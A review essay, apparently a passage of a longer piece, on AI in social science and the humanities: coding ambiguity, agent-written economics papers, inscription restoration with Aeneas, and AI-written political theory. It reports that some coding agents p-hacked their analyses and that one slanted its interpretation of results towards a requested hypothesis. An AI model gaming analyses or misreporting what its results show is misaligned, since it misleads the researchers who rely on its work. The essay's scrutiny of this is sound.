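These corrections treat the expert's label as the truth, which many interpretive scholars would reject. Nakamura and colleagues cite the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who held that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities. One skilled reader may take the post "Another triumph for the minister" as sarcasm and code it as hostile, while another takes it as praise, and nothing in the post settles the matter. If the dataset records a single "correct" label, the disagreement is lost, and the correction moves the model's average towards whichever reading the expert preferred.

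The models in Nakamura and colleagues' study had trouble with the same texts as people did. For each text, the team held out one of the three human coders and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out coder 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 per cent when they disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another much more about the texts that divided the humans. A mismatch between a model and an expert may therefore be due to an ambiguous text rather than an error by the model.

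Defenders of machine coding can reply that human coding also hides disagreement. Research teams take a majority vote or ask a senior colleague to decide, and then analyse one label per text. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their error rates apply to the texts that leave the least room for interpretation. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the "true" label for a subjective task as the one that a project's procedure for settling disputes would assign, and do not claim that it is objectively right. Their method extends the correction to projects where ordinary coders label a sample and an expert reviews only some of it.

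This reply is fair about the final dataset, but a human team usually reports its alpha, so readers can see how much the coders disagreed. Running one model once produces no such record. Running several models restores some of the disagreement, though models trained on similar data may share a reading that many people would dispute. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes the general point that coders can consistently agree on the wrong thing.

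Some disagreement comes from a vague codebook rather than the texts. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close. But a codebook can also produce agreement by narrowing the concept. If "hostile" meant "contains an insult from this list", everyone would agree, but the sarcastic posts would no longer be coded as hostile.

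To handle the remaining ambiguity, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, with the result calculated once counting every ambiguous text as hostile and once counting none. Experts judge which texts are ambiguous in a random sample, and disagreement among several models helps estimate how many there are in the rest. Suppose 35 per cent of group A's posts and 25 per cent of group B's are clearly hostile, and another 10 per cent in each group are ambiguous. Group A's share is then between 35 and 45 per cent and group B's between 25 and 35, so the gap is between 0 and 20 points. The extremes are unlikely, because they require counting every ambiguous post in one group as hostile and none in the other. Treating ambiguous posts the same way in both groups gives a gap of 10 points.

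## Economics and political science papers written by AI agents

Some economists and political scientists now have AI agents choose the question, design the comparison and write the paper. The agents write and run their own statistical code, and can turn a question into a finished paper without a person making any of the decisions in between. Social scientists who use a language model only to classify texts still choose the question, design the comparison and write the paper themselves.

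The decision that takes the most expert judgement is often the identification strategy, the argument that a comparison in the data reveals cause and effect. Suppose a country bans new holiday homes in some towns, and building there falls from 100 houses a year to 80. In towns without the ban, it falls from 100 to 95. Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one change from the other:

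(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15

The ban appears to have reduced building by 15 houses a year. Any statistics program can do this subtraction, but the result measures the effect of the ban only if building would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups of towns. If the towns with the ban were ski resorts that were already losing visitors, the estimate would be wrong even if the code had no mistakes.

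### How the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project works

David Yanagizawa-Drott, an economist at the University of Zurich, launched Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) in early 2026. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the project exists because researchers never rigorously evaluate the vast majority of the world's policies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does most of the project's work.

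An agent chooses its own research question by proposing a policy and an effect that the policy may have had. It then looks for public data, such as surveys, administrative statistics and government records, and downloads them. Zampa (2026) notes in *Following the Crowd* that nobody collects data by hand for any of the papers. The agent estimates the effect, mostly with code written in R, and drafts the paper. Other language models then comment on the tables and figures, review the prose and write simulated referee reports, according to a summary titled *Project APE*. One APE paper found that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially reduced investment in construction. Another found that Egypt's 2016 currency depreciation affected makers of consumer goods more than makers of capital goods.

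Papers that pass every stage enter a tournament against human-written papers from top economics journals. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which one a person wrote, and the project swaps their order in case the model favours whichever comes first. The project instructs the model to reward novel questions, credible identification (even when the paper finds no effect) and openness about limitations. The TrueSkill rating system uses the wins and losses to estimate each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It ranks papers by μ − 3σ, so a paper with a couple of lucky wins stays low until it has won many more matches.

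Zampa collected the ratings of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April 2026. On the Elo scale, the human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. In chess, a gap of 480 points means that the stronger player should score about 94 per cent of the points. The tournament's judge can compare how credible two papers look, but it has no independent record of what the Swiss ban did. The human papers may also have been in its training data, since early versions of journal articles often circulate online.

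### Errors in AI papers and in published ones

Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 APE papers. It found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, including some that invalidated a paper's main result. The Economist reported these findings and ran its own exercise with Refine, a company that the economist Ben Golub founded to check research with AI. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person looked them over for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

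The figures of 84 and 10 per cent are not directly comparable. The two teams used different checkers, and an error that one called severe might not have counted as grave for the other. The journal articles had also been refereed and revised, while the APE papers had faced only simulated referees. Economists' first drafts would be a fairer comparison.

AI did much of the checking in both exercises, and AI checkers vary widely in how many errors they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, so two checkers could report very different error rates for the same papers. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human referees do no better on this kind of test. In the controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as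 Researchers* (2026) reviews, referees found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses.

Checkers can also raise false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Using several models helps less with false alarms than with finding errors, because only one model needs to catch an error, but voting down a false alarm requires models that make different mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

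APE would have a serious problem even if its verifier were poor. If the verifier wrongly reported a severe error in half of the papers that had none, about 684 of the 1,000 papers would still need to contain a real one for it to flag 842, and more if it also missed some. APE itself warns people not to base policy on its papers. The Refine figure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many grave errors the models and the human reviewer overlooked.

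### Following a method and choosing one

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents can carry out a method someone else has chosen. They took 48 papers in economics and political science whose results human researchers had already reproduced by running the original code. A language model extracted a description of each paper's method and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write its own code to fill in the tables without seeing the paper or the original code.

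Between 75 and 91 per cent of each agent's regression coefficients had the same sign as in the original paper. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68 per cent. The best agent produced 86 per cent of the coefficients it should have, and over 80 per cent of those fell within the original estimate's margin of error. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents again on 20 of the papers, the results differed between runs by more than that margin in 25 to 32 per cent of comparisons.

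Another AI system then compared the agents' code with the authors' to find the source of each discrepancy. It attributed the largest share to incomplete or inaccurate descriptions of methods in the papers, and the second largest to mistakes by the agents. For example, one paper did not specify how party affiliation was recorded in its data. Claude Code assumed that 100 stood for Democrats, while another agent correctly assumed 200. A strong agent can thus conceal a gap in a paper by guessing what its authors did, as an experienced colleague might. Stronger agents also made fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining discrepancies came from the papers.

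The Economist wrote that the AI and the human work were about equally to blame. Human auditors examined 49 of the attributions, confirmed only 33 and were unsure about another ten, so the split is too uncertain to support either version. An incomplete description also doesn't make a paper's findings wrong.

Agents did much worse in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The AI-led teams reproduced only 37 per cent of results, found fewer errors of every kind and proposed weaker robustness checks (repeating an analysis with different choices). People working with AI did about as well as people without it on most measures, but found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37 per cent as a lower bound on what AI can do. Their task was also broader than filling in tables for papers known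 to be reproducible.

An APE agent has to choose its own method, and there is more reason to doubt that it does this well. *AI One-Shot Papers* recounts that Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale looked at 592 APE papers and found that 64 per cent used difference-in-differences or event studies, a related method that tracks an effect over time. Only about 35 per cent of comparable working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research even mention difference-in-differences. He thinks it is the easiest method to apply mechanically but takes a good deal of discretion to apply well.

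*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which used agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers in many different ways, gives some support to this concern. Claims based on difference-in-differences were less robust on average than those based on regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. The most influential choice was usually how to define the outcome, which is a judgement about what the question means.

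The Economist also cites an experiment in which APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution. This is hard to reconcile with severe errors in 842 papers, unless many of those errors were in the choice of method. That is plausible, because Kohler and colleagues' agents did well with methods that experts had chosen and referees had examined, while APE's agents had no such guidance.

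### Finding the flaw in a theory paper

Economic theory offers a clearer test of judgement because a proof is either valid or not. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) took four published papers with errors he had helped identify or correct. He asked AI systems about the faulty result in each, then pressed them on their answers.

| Paper | Gemini's first answer | Claude's first answer | ChatGPT Pro's first answer |
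|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Proof is sound | Result is correct | Result is correct, but the proof has a gap elsewhere |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Proof is sound | Proof is essentially correct | Found the error and proved the result another way |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Proof is sound | Proof is correct | Found key gaps |

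The error in Jean Tirole's paper on asset bubbles had gone uncorrected for more than 40 years, while the paper was cited more than 2,000 times. His proof assumes that the interest rate settles at a particular value as one term in the model shrinks to zero. It does not rule out that the interest rate grows without limit while the economy's capital runs out. Toda also paid $50 for a Refine report on this paper, which raised several issues, none of which looked serious. Once he pointed to the faulty step, ChatGPT Pro identified the problem, and after several more prompts it constructed a full counterexample.

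Toda concludes that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but cannot be relied on to find it. His results are more mixed. ChatGPT Pro found the flaw in Kocherlakota's paper on the first request. The faulty step is the assumption that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of some minimum size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample, because it swings between −1 and 1 forever in smaller and smaller steps. Toda thought the model's corrected proof was more elegant than the one he had co-written.

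However, he and Kocherlakota had published that correction in 2023, so the model may have learned it in training. He considers the Tirole test the cleanest because he turned off web search and the journal published the correction only that month, although a working paper had been online since July 2025. He also told the systems which result to check in each paper. This was a substantial hint, because a referee has to decide which of a paper's many steps to suspect.

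Human referees often do not check the steps of a proof either. Toda reports that ten reviewers and advisers at four journals assessed a flawed paper of his, and that none seemed to have read the proof. He therefore thinks a competent person using a frontier model would probably check an argument's logic better than a typical referee.

### When another analysis costs almost nothing

An economist can analyse the same data in many defensible ways, for example by dropping a year, adding a control variable or defining the outcome differently. Trying such variations until one gives a statistically significant result is p-hacking, and journals guard against it by asking for robustness checks.

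Fishman and Sekeres, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, argue that standards of evidence like this depend on what evidence costs. In their model, a researcher pays for each test, keeps testing as long as another test seems worth the price, and discloses results selectively. As a simplified example, suppose a publication is worth $100,000 to her and each test costs $100. If her hypothesis is false, one test in 20 will favour it by chance, so she needs about 1,000 tests to get 50 favourable ones. Those would cost $100,000, as much as the publication is worth, so she has no reason to run them. If the hypothesis is true and four tests in five favour it, 50 favourable tests cost only about $6,250. A journal that demands 50 favourable tests will therefore deter the false paper but not the true one.

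If an agent can run each test for $1, getting the false paper to meet the same standard costs only $1,000. The journal would have to demand 5,000 checks to deter it again. According to The Economist, Fishman and Sekeres calculate that the required number would rise from 50 for a human author to 7,000 for an agent. In the simplified example, that increase corresponds to tests becoming 140 times cheaper. Their model also allows for correlated tests, which are usual when someone reruns one dataset with small changes, so the number of checks need not rise in exact proportion to the fall in cost.

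Few referees could read 7,000 checks. Fishman and Sekeres recommend that researchers instead commit in advance to the whole set of analyses they might run, so that editors can audit all of them and not just the reported result. Higher submission fees would not achieve the same thing. The *Journal of Political Economy* plans to charge up to $500 per paper from 2027 to discourage low-quality submissions, but a fee per paper does not make each additional test more expensive.

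Agents seem to search for a favourable result in some settings but not others. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to do so in one case and p-hacked up to 100 per cent of their analyses in another. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose whichever defensible approach gave the result that best matched a hypothesis. The agents' estimates hardly moved towards the hypothesis, but one agent became more willing to interpret its estimates as support, which a reader who checked only its code would have missed.

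AI agents can produce biased results without being asked to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different personas drew different conclusions from the same data, although they had instructions to be rigorous and both human and AI reviewers found no major errors in their methods. AI can also fit different theories to the same result. Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable human work* describes how researchers took 95 signals from a data-mining exercise and had Claude write four papers about each one, with a different hypothesis in each paper to explain the same result. A reader who saw only one of the four papers might think its hypothesis was the reason the researchers had examined the signal.

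AI agents also make it easier to audit published papers. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) presents a pipeline that varies a published paper's analytical choices and counts how often the effect keeps its direction and stays statistically significant. An agent then looks up what the original authors wrote about the choices that most threaten their conclusion. If they claimed that a check made no difference, the agent reruns it. Such an audit can reveal that a result depends on an unusual choice, but someone still has to decide whether that choice was right.

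### Kustov's claim

Alexander Kustov, who studies public opinion on immigration at the University of Notre Dame, wrote on X that "AI can already do social science research better than most professors with PhDs." The News International's *AI is changing academic research and surpassing PhD scholars* reports his claim that AI can write a paper good enough for a top journal for roughly $100 and a few hours of prompting. The sociologist Tibor Rutar, for example, produced what the article calls a publishable paper by prompting alone. The political scientist Yascha Mounk has made a similar claim about political theory. Kustov expects original thinking and verification to become the most valuable skills for junior scholars.

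Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, agrees that AI writes better literature reviews and expects it to take over peer review. But he says "the real science is the question, the pre-analysis plan, and the analysis." Researchers write a pre-analysis plan before they see the results, to set out which tests they will run. On this view, experts contribute mostly through decisions they make before any code runs. The economist Dani Rodrik of Harvard told The Economist that researchers should think of AI as a co-author, though he sees much uncertainty about which models are right and how far the evidence extends.

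The APE tournament doesn't refute Kustov, because his claim was about most professors, who never publish in the journals that supplied the human papers. Zampa similarly suggests a comparison with a wider pool that includes unpublished and rejected work. Brodeur and colleagues' results count against Kustov more directly, at least for checking research, since human teams clearly beat the AI-led ones. The errors in APE papers count against him only if ordinary professors make fewer. Running the same verifier on a random sample of their working papers could show whether they do.

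Zampa also asked whether the AI papers did better on well-studied topics. For each paper, he measured how similar its abstract was to the 100 closest matches among 1.67 million economics abstracts. AI papers scored 45 Elo points higher on average for each standard deviation increase in similarity (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 83). For human papers, the difference was 11 points (−34 to 56).

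The data can't establish The Economist's conclusion that humans do equally well whatever the size of the literature, because there are only 41 human papers and the interval for humans includes the estimate for AI. The effect is also small, at 45 points, which is less than a tenth of the gap between human and AI papers. The judge is a language model, so it may simply give higher scores to papers on familiar topics.

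If the pattern is real, agents will add most to the fields that already have the most research. Zampa worries about what happens if universities respond by hiring fewer junior researchers. Kustov, too, thinks agents threaten the apprenticeship in which research assistants clean data and run regressions. That work has traditionally taught economists to recognise when two groups of towns are not comparable.

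## Restoring and dating ancient inscriptions

Epigraphers, the scholars who study inscriptions, also take years to develop expertise and tend to specialise in particular regions or periods, according to Evans (2025) in *AI for the ancient world*. Shaw (2025), in *The mysteries of Roman inscriptions are being solved with a new AI*, reports that about 1,500 Latin inscriptions are found each year, often with parts broken off or worn away. An epigrapher tries to restore the missing words, date the text and work out where it came from.

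She does this mostly by finding parallels. Suppose a gravestone breaks off after VIXIT AN. Many Roman epitaphs contain the phrase VIXIT ANNIS ("lived for years") followed by a number, so she can confidently restore the rest of ANNIS, but not the person's age. If the parallels differ in wording, she can count how often each version occurs, but the result depends heavily on what she remembers reading. The Cambridge classicist Mary Beard, quoted by Fine Books & Collections (2025), says that breakthroughs in the field have tended to rely on individual scholars' memory, subjective judgement and guesswork.

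### How Aeneas works

Aeneas, which Google DeepMind developed with the University of Nottingham and other universities, does all three tasks. It builds on Ithaca, a system for Greek inscriptions that Assael and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026), Ithaca was trained on 78,608 inscriptions and raised historians' accuracy at restoring texts from 25 to 72 per cent.

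For Aeneas, the developers merged three databases into a collection of 176,861 Latin inscriptions dating from the seventh century BCE to the eighth century CE. The system processes text one character at a time, with one symbol standing for each missing letter and another for a gap of unknown length. A large neural network processes the surviving text and passes the result to three smaller ones. The first produces a ranked list of restorations, the second assigns probabilities to possible dates, and the third estimates which of 62 Roman provinces the text came from. Only the third also uses a picture of the inscription, which was available for just 5 per cent of the collection.

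To find parallels, Aeneas converts each inscription into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its wording, date and origin. Similar inscriptions get similar numbers, so the system can rank the whole collection by how close each text is to the new one. When developers tested this on an altar from Mainz, Germany, Aeneas retrieved another altar from the same region, though it had been given no information that the two were connected. It also dated the Mainz altar to about 214 CE, three years after the actual dedication.

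An epigrapher still has to read the stone. When The Debrief published *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin*, the public version of Aeneas did not accept pictures, so users had to type in the surviving letters. Deciding which letters survive on a worn surface also takes expert judgement, and Aeneas's answer depends on it.

### The experiment with historians

The developers recruited 23 people with epigraphic expertise, from master's students to professors, and gave them 60 inscriptions with some of the text removed. The participants worked under a time limit, first alone and then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions.

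The developers scored restorations by character error rate, which is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to get the true text, divided by the length of that text. Restoring VIXIT ("lived") as VICIT ("won") gets one letter in five wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent, although it changes the meaning completely. They scored dates by their distance from the range historians had previously given. The table combines figures from The Debrief and Google DeepMind's *Aeneas*.

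| | Character error rate | Correct province | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 39.0% | 27.0% | 31 years |
| Aeneas alone | 23.1% | 66.7% | 13 years |
| Historians with Aeneas | 21.4% | Above 66.7% | 14 years |

Historians using Aeneas did best at restoring texts and identifying where they came from, while Aeneas alone did best at dating them. The historians did best overall when they had both its predictions and the parallel inscriptions.

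Aeneas helped the historians far more than they improved on it. A historian who copied its answers would have had an error rate only 1.7 points higher than one who worked with it, and her dates would have been about a year more accurate. These averages do not show how many participants were in effect copying. That would require data on how often they overruled Aeneas and how often they were right to do so. The differences between Aeneas alone and historians with Aeneas are also too small to support a firm ranking. With 60 inscriptions, one more correct province would have raised Aeneas's score by the same 1.7 points.

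The historians' own scores probably understate what they can do. According to the BBC's *Gaps in our knowledge of ancient Rome could be filled by AI*, filling gaps from parallels can take months or years, and the participants did not have that long. Some may also have been working outside their specialism. The experiment shows that Aeneas is better than epigraphers working under time pressure, but it does not show that Aeneas is better than a specialist who has spent a year on one inscription.

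Participants found the parallels a useful starting point for research in 90 per cent of cases, and Aeneas raised their confidence by 44 per cent. One told the developers that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription". Another, quoted in ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*, said that their own search had become too narrow. The participants' extra confidence was reasonable on average, since their errors fell, but it would be harmful on an unusual inscription, where Aeneas is more likely to be wrong.

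### The date of the Res Gestae

The *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* is the emperor Augustus's own account of his achievements. The best-known copy is on the walls of a temple in Ankara. Historians have long disagreed about when he composed it. The text is a hard test for a dating system because it mentions many dates and places unrelated to when or where it was written.

Aeneas's predicted dates formed two peaks, a smaller one around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE, which matched the two main positions in the dispute. A single average would have been much less useful. If a third of the probability lay around 5 BCE and two-thirds around 15 CE, the average would be about 9 CE, which matches neither position.

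Alison Cooley, a University of Warwick historian who co-wrote the paper on Aeneas, examined the result. In the university's *AI meets antiquity*, she says the system picked up on spelling, vocabulary and political language, and found the same features in texts from thousands of miles away. This suggests that the dates mentioned in the text did not mislead it.

However, the result does not help settle the dispute. Aeneas was trained on dates that historians had assigned to other inscriptions, so it may have reproduced their disagreement without adding any evidence. The larger peak does not support the later date either. A historian who favours that date would have to show that particular spellings or titles in the inscription were rare before 10 CE, which she could do without citing Aeneas.

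### What a historian can check

A historian can check the parallels Aeneas gives her because each one is a published inscription. She can look it up, see whether it resembles hers, and examine the evidence for its date. This makes Aeneas easier to check than AlphaFold, which doesn't give biologists a list of similar proteins.

She cannot check why the system ranked one parallel above another, or why the words it highlights point to a particular date. She also sees only the parallels near the top of the list. If ten similar inscriptions support an early date and the system ranks them all low, she may never learn that they exist. She can search the collection herself, but Aeneas was meant to save her that work.

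In *Conversing with antiquity*, Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael describe a newer tool that lets historians query Aeneas through Gemini, Google's language model. They tried it on a lead tablet from Bath on which a woman named Basilia cursed whoever had stolen her silver ring. Aeneas gave a date and place within the ranges that historians had proposed, and the tool wrote an explanation. The paper compares this explanation to an epigrapher's commentary and calls it a transparent account of how the system reached its conclusion. Calling it transparent claims too much, because Gemini works from Aeneas's outputs and can write a convincing commentary whether or not Aeneas relied on the features mentioned. The commentary may still be a good argument for the date, and a historian can judge it as one, but should not treat it as a record of what Aeneas did.

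*AI Historian* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of this difficulty by leaving the conclusions to historians. It collects dated evidence about people from scattered historical narratives and links each item to the original passage.

### The pull of common formulas

In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) tested Aeneas on 1,184 Latin legal documents that notaries in Bologna wrote between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. The documents had never been public, so no model could have learned the answers. The team trained Aeneas further on most of them, made artificial gaps in the rest and counted how often Aeneas's first suggestion was exactly right.

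| Part of document | Gap length known | Gap length unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Opening formulas and date | 68% | 38% |
| Main text | 50% | 23% |
| Closing formulas and witnesses | 53% | 27% |
| Notary's preliminary summary | 41% | 19% |

Aeneas was best at the opening formulas and worst at the summaries, whose wording varies much more. Zhang and colleagues point out that the summaries were also scarcer in the training documents, so unusual wording may not be the only reason. Aeneas also did much worse on long gaps. When the length of the gap was known, its first suggestion was right for 72 per cent of gaps of up to seven characters but only 29 per cent of longer ones. Its first ten suggestions included the right answer for only 35 per cent of the longer gaps.

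Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, found a similar pattern when he gave Aeneas about two-thirds of a complete inscription from Germany. He told The Debrief that it got the style and approximate date right and restored common words, but was "not even close" on names and numbers. This was a single trial, but names and numbers, such as the age on the broken epitaph, are often what a historian most wants to learn from an inscription.

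The errors also tend to favour common formulas. Suppose that 80 out of 100 damaged epitaphs originally had one formula and 20 had another, and that nothing in the surviving text indicates which. The best guess for each epitaph is the common formula. That guess will be right in 80 per cent of cases, but the rarer formula will disappear from the restored texts, misleading a historian tracing its spread. Human epigraphers who rely on parallel texts run the same risk, but an AI system can repeat the guess across thousands of texts in an afternoon. If editors then add its restorations to the databases, later systems will count them as further examples of the common formula. Sommerschield and colleagues already use the newer tool to study whole collections, including the fragmentary lead tablets on which visitors to the Greek sanctuary of Dodona wrote questions for its oracle. For work like that,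 it would be safer to keep the full list of probabilities for each gap than to fill in the most likely answer.

### Newer systems and general language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested general language models without special training on the documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro restored 20 per cent of the gaps correctly at the first attempt when given their length. This rose to 26 per cent when the prompt included worked examples and lists of the words that most often appear beside similar gaps, much like the parallels an epigrapher would consult. An older model, Llama, restored only 6 per cent even with this help, compared with 51 per cent for Aeneas. But when the length was unknown, Aeneas and DeepSeek both scored 24 per cent, so specialised training gave no advantage. The team used only models that anyone can download, and the strongest commercial ones might do better.

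Cullhed (2024), in *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, adapted a general model by training it on Greek texts. It was better than Ithaca at restoration but worse at placing and dating. Its dates for inscriptions were off by 37 years on average, but the median error was only three years, so most dates were close and a few were very far out. Aeneas's average error of 13 years could also reflect small errors on most inscriptions and very large ones on a few.

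*Stoicheia* (2026) introduces a newer system for Greek and compares it with Aeneas and Ithaca on the same inscriptions. The new system's first suggestion was right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for Aeneas and 63.0 per cent for Ithaca. The difference between Aeneas and Ithaca was not statistically significant, although Google DeepMind had said that basing its Greek system on Aeneas improved performance overall.

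All these systems need large digital collections, and few ancient languages have one. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* notes that Armenian has no collection on the scale of those for Greek and Latin, and no comparable model. Even in Latin, Aeneas works best on the periods for which historians have the most evidence. Epigraphers could therefore come to favour texts that are already well studied. Evans hopes for the opposite, because Aeneas may help specialists work outside their own region or period.

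### Letters that are truly lost

Researchers test a restoration system by hiding legible letters and comparing its suggestions with them. For a real gap, they can compare its suggestions only with a scholar's restoration. *Apollo Restore* (2026) gives an example from a building inscription in Roman Cyprus, where the modern editor completed a broken phrase as "they erected it from their own means". The system's first suggestion was "they erected it in year", and its second matched the editor's. Either would make sense, so scoring the first as an error assumes that the editor guessed correctly.

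Zhang and colleagues excluded real gaps from their test for this reason. The Bologna documents contain more than 6,000 real gaps. Palaeographers, who study old handwriting, had restored the text in about half and could estimate only the length of most of the others. The artificial gaps were probably easier to fill than the worst real ones, since the team placed them in undamaged passages and left out the most extreme lengths.

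A plausible but wrong restoration lowers the system's score when the gap is artificial, but in a real gap nobody can tell it from a correct one, so it can stay in the scholarly record indefinitely. Evans therefore thinks restoration is probably the Aeneas feature with the least practical value for research, though it may seem the most exciting. He compares it to a human expert's speculation, which can also lead unwary readers to "unsafe conclusions".

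Epigraphers are still better placed to check an AI's answers than philosophers or political theorists, whose questions have no scored answers, because missing pieces of inscriptions are sometimes found. A newly found piece would show whether the editor or the system was right. Researchers could publish Aeneas's restorations of well-known broken inscriptions now and score them as fragments are found, much as CASP tests predictions of protein structures. Collecting many results would take decades, but they would test the system on the gaps that epigraphers want to fill.

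## AI-written philosophy and political theory

Philosophers and political theorists have no record of right answers to check a paper against. A theorist who asks whether technology companies threaten democracy has to decide what democracy requires, and her colleagues use their expertise to judge her answer by the quality of her argument. Language models can now write whole papers of this kind. The controlled tests so far have used much shorter pieces, and they measured whether readers could tell a model's writing from a philosopher's or which they preferred.

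### Mounk's experiment

In 2026 Yascha Mounk, who trained as a political theorist, tested whether AI could write a competent paper in his old field. He describes the attempt in *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*, published in Persuasion. He expected political theory to be easy for a language model in some ways, because it needs no new data and its classic texts probably appear often in the training material. But a theorist also has to find something new to say about questions that people have argued over for thousands of years.

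Mounk asked Claude Opus 4.6 to help him write a paper that a top journal could publish. Claude looked at recent articles and proposed five ideas, and Mounk picked one that seemed promising. He then uploaded two articles from the journal *Political Theory* and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions. They went through the paper section by section, and Mounk gave one round of general comments on each. For instance, he thought the section on John Stuart Mill spent too long on the defence of free speech in *On Liberty*, which every political theorist knows, and told Claude to quote more obscure texts, such as letters. The work took less than two hours, including his reading time.

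Claude's paper is about "epistemic domination", meaning an actor's arbitrary power to shape the conditions in which a political community forms its beliefs. Political theorists have compared a company's power over its workers with a government's power over its citizens. Claude claims that this comparison misses a more important power, the one technology companies have over what people encounter and what seems plausible to them. Claude traces the worry back to Mill and to Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote about the pressure of majority opinion in America.

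Mounk found the paper "depressingly good" and was confident that a serious journal would publish it after minor revisions. He admitted that it was not very original and that reviewers could find objections. Claude had urged him to verify some page numbers and wording, but he checked only a few of the quotations, which seemed correct. He considered submitting the paper to a journal under false pretences, as the physicist Alan Sokal once did with a deliberately absurd article, but decided against it because the ethics are contested.

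Some readers replied that Mounk had really written the paper himself, with a great deal of help. They argued that he knew which of the five ideas was promising, which journal to imitate and why another summary of *On Liberty* would bore a theorist, and they doubted he could have done as well in a field he didn't know. Others thought the paper was poor. One complained that it combined two familiar claims, that companies resemble states and that they influence what people believe, and used famous names and a new term to make them look profound.

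Mounk called his own contribution "very minimal", but he didn't try the experiment without it, so its effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having political theorists and scholars from other fields produce papers with the same model, then asking referees to judge them.

More basically, his verdict on the paper is weak evidence because he was the only judge and knew who had written it. In *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, Potash (2026) was much less impressed by a book he had Claude write on how AI could improve human lives. He read it closely and found "anodyne optimism", the rhetoric of corporate management and prose that broke down into jargon as the text grew longer. A book is much harder to keep coherent than an article, so both verdicts may be fair.

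A blind trial with referees would be more informative. Editors could mix 30 AI-written papers with 30 human submissions and send them to specialists who did not know which were which. The editors would have to decide in advance how much a person could steer the model. They would also have to include every paper the model finished, because Mounk described a single attempt and his method may often fail. The trial would show how the AI papers compared with ordinary submissions and how much the referees agreed.

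It would still not show whether the papers were right. A journal may publish one article arguing that epistemic domination is the greatest threat to democracy and, a year later, another arguing that the concept is confused. Both may deserve publication even though they cannot both be correct.

### The model of Daniel Dennett

Well before current models existed, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran a blind test of AI-written philosophy. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each, without selecting the best.

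Participants had to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 per cent. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 per cent. Ordinary readers averaged 1.2 correct answers out of five, or 24 per cent, barely better than guessing.

A score of 51 per cent overstates how often the experts recognised Dennett, because some of their guesses would have been lucky. Suppose an expert recognises his answer in a proportion k of cases and guesses in the rest. Her success rate is

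k + (1 − k)/5

which equals 51 per cent when k is about 0.39. The experts therefore did as well as someone who recognised Dennett about four times in ten and otherwise picked at random. For the ordinary readers, k is 0.05. The real process was probably messier, since people could rule out one or two weak answers and guess among the others.

On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. This is striking for a model as limited as GPT-3, but the test measured resemblance to Dennett, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues treated as only an indirect measure of quality. An answer can sound like Dennett and be badly argued. Dennett's own answer may also be wrong, since many philosophers reject his account of consciousness. A model that gave a better answer than his in a different style would have been easier to spot, and so would have done worse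 on the test.

### Blind ratings of moral advice

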